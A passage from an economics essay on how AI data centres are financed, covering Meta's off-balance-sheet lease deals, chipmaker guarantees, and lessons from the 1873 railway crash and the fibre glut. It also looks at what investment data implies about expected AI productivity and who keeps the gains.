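Neither the future rent nor the guarantee appeared as a liability on Meta's balance sheet. The rent had not started, and Meta thought it probably wouldn't have to pay under the guarantee, according to 董 in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise, because Meta must either renew the lease or leave. This is slightly overstated, since Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee if it left and the campus sold for more than the minimum. But he is right that Meta's reported debt understates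 what it has agreed to pay.

Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Meta covers the difference through its rent, which adds at least $270 million a year on $27 billion of debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it like a software company and might value it less if it carried debt like a utility. Meta presumably also values being able to leave every four years.

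Borrowing has since become more expensive. In July 2026 Meta used the same structure for a data centre in El Paso, Texas, with funds managed by BlackRock owning 80%, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*. The project sold $12.55 billion of bonds at about 7.5%, according to 李. Hyperion's bonds yielded about half a percentage point less that day. The difference costs about $63 million a year, which is unlikely to change Meta's plans but matters more to weaker borrowers. CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

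Aldasoro and colleagues point out that private credit funds charge AI-related companies about the same interest as other borrowers, while shareholders value AI companies as if they will earn exceptional profits. They conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits. I don't think either has to be true, because a loan pays the same interest however well the borrower does.

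A small chance of enormous profits can justify a high share price without making a loan any safer. Most borrowers in the loan data are also much smaller than the companies known for their high share prices, since the average loan is $169 million.

### The railway crash of 1873

American companies laid about 33,000 miles of railway track between 1868 and 1873, and sold bonds to pay for much of it. The Northern Pacific was building across land with few settlers, so it had little freight to carry until more people came. Its banker, Jay Cooke & Company, couldn't sell the railway's bonds fast enough and failed on 18 September 1873. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Eighty-nine of the country's 364 railway companies went bankrupt in the depression that followed, which lasted until 1879.

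The crash interrupted the railway boom, but the network still grew from about 70,000 miles in 1873 to more than 160,000 in 1890. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, finished its line in 1883 and went bankrupt again in 1893. Long-lived track therefore did not guarantee a profit, even for those who took over after the first bankruptcy.

Users did much better. The average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile roughly halved between 1870 and 1890, although other prices were falling too. Farmers in Iowa could sell grain in Chicago, specialise in the crops that suited their land and justify buying machinery. Kshirsagar points out that they kept these gains whoever owned the line, even after seven financial groups came to control two-thirds of the mileage. Similarly, the collapse of Samuel Insull's electricity empire in 1932 cost investors more than $2 billion, but the power stations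 kept running.

### The fibre glut

In the late 1990s, telecom companies and their investors widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

Less than 3% of the installed fibre was in use in 2002, according to a widely repeated estimate attributed to the research firm TeleGeography. The figure overstates the waste, because the unused fibre accounted for much less than 97% of the spending. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre laid in it, so companies sensibly laid spare strands while the trench was open. New equipment also let each strand carry much more data, so fewer strands were needed to carry the traffic.

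Investors in the networks still lost heavily. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Global Crossing listed about $22 billion in assets when it failed, and a new owner bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. Owners who had paid so little could sell capacity cheaply and still profit. Online shops, video services and cloud computing companies used the surviving networks, though some of that fibre would have been laid later anyway.

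Suppliers made the telecom bust worse by lending customers the money to buy their equipment. The AI chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom are now doing something similar by backing their customers' borrowing with residual value guarantees. 董, citing Bloomberg, puts such guarantees at about $70 billion in August 2026. If demand falls, a chipmaker that has given them loses sales and has to pay its customers' lenders at the same time.

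### What would survive an AI crash

The common, reassuring argument from this history, that somebody will find a use for any surplus data centres, is weaker for AI because about two-thirds of the money goes on short-lived computing equipment. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips last one to three years, which is at the low end of estimates. Alphabet, as quoted by Fitzgerald, gives its servers and networking equipment useful lives of six years, and its data centres 7 to 40 years.

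The table shows how much of the original cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus would remain if nobody replaced anything. The calculation is based on the assumptions that buildings, power equipment and railways last forty years and that each asset loses value evenly over its life.

| Years after opening | Campus, chips last 3 years | Campus, chips last 6 years | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
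| 2 | 53% | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 28% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 24% | 24% | 75% |

Chips might stay in use longer after a crash than during a boom. When power is scarce, an owner has good reason to replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity. After a crash there would be power to spare. Electricity costs the campus about a tenth as much as its computing equipment, so someone who bought the equipment cheaply could make a profit while charging prices that would have ruined the first owner. Kshirsagar's claim that two-year-old chips would be "comparatively worthless" therefore seems too strong, though the chips would remain useful for a few years rather than decades.

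The buildings and power lines would last, but they may not suit the next user. A remote campus designed for one tenant is worth much less if that tenant leaves, while a railway between two towns can serve whoever lives there. Newer chips may also need more cooling than an older building can provide. The grid connection could be the most valuable thing left because a new one can take up to ten years to get, even though it accounts for only part of the $0.4 billion spent on power infrastructure.

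Trained models would survive as well. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, and running it takes far less equipment than training it. Kshirsagar suggests that these open models could be what remains useful after an AI bust. They might be a closer equivalent to the old railway track than the data centres are, although users would still need working chips to run them.

### What the spending says about expected returns

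*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the buildout to infer the productivity companies expect from AI. This reverses the approach of Li's model, described earlier, which starts with a gain in productivity and calculates how much capital it requires.

They treat the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022 as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. In the model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by m, the companies expand their capital by the same factor in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three:

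620 × (m − 1) + 0.25 × 620 + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m = 2,452

Solving this gives m ≈ 2.7. About $1,050 billion of the spending expands the stock of equipment, and the other $1,400 billion replaces what wears out.

The result doesn't depend too heavily on the inputs. m falls to about 2.3 if equipment lasts six years instead of four, and rises to 3.0 if it lasts three. If spending in 2027 is no higher than in 2026, m is 2.4.

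The factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, a small part of the economy. Wachter and Wachter calculate that it would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Their most dramatic scenario adds 58 points, but it assumes two further jumps in productivity, each with a 50% chance. They chose that probability to represent maximum uncertainty and did not infer it from spending.

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a return of 15% a year, on top of the 25% needed for replacement. The enlarged stock of about $1,670 billion would therefore have to earn some $670 billion a year after staff, electricity and other running costs, up from about $250 billion before the boom. Amazon expects its cloud business alone to reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue, before costs, within five to ten years, so the sum isn't absurd, but the companies need most of it sooner.

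All of this assumes that the companies expect the last dollar they invest to break even. The implied gain in productivity is larger if they expect to do better, and the gain may not exist if they are wrong. The same method, applied to telecom companies in 1999, would have implied a large expected gain shortly before many of them failed.

Competition could also inflate the estimate, since several companies may each be building enough to win the same customers. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company, and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will also invest as if its productivity had jumped. Oracle's figure probably reflects its small size in 2022 more than what AI can do. The method gives good evidence of how much the companies are betting,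 but only weak evidence that the bet will pay off.

### Who keeps the gains

Owners invest according to the gains they expect to keep, not the gains that go to others. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railway companies captured 7% of the return on their lines, which would make railway spending a very poor guide to what railways were worth to everyone else.

Kshirsagar gives three reasons why the owners of earlier networks kept so little. Regulators limited what they could charge. The owners couldn't see which customers were using the network most profitably. They also found it hard to enter their customers' businesses, since running a railway doesn't teach a company how to grow wheat. Kshirsagar argues that none of this protects the customers of AI companies, because no regulator sets the price of AI, suppliers can see how customers use their models, and companies such as Microsoft and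 Google already sell software that competes with their customers' products.

The timing suggests that regulation was not the main reason. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but by Kshirsagar's account it had little effect for nearly two decades, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate is for 1890, within that period. The price of fibre capacity collapsed because too many companies had too much to sell. Competition and overbuilding can keep prices down without a regulator, but less dependably, because companies that survive a crash often buy those that fail.

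Charging by use doesn't by itself capture customers' gains either. A law firm and a student can pay the same price for the same amount of text and get very different value from it, just as two factories could with the same amount of electricity. To capture more of the law firm's gain, a supplier would have to charge it more or start offering legal services. Offering legal services is the more serious threat, because an AI company can enter a new line of business far more easily than a railway could enter farming.

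Competition among suppliers still looks fairly strong. Kshirsagar describes closed coalitions in which OpenAI depends on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon, but Wachter and Wachter report that OpenAI has committed to use 2 GW of Amazon's chips. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen very quickly, which suggests that suppliers are not keeping most of the gains. Competition could weaken if only two or three companies can afford to keep replacing their chips.

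If prices stay low, AI could repeat the railway pattern, with those who financed the data centres losing money while customers gain. Railway customers could go on using the old track for decades, but AI customers would soon need somebody to pay for new chips.
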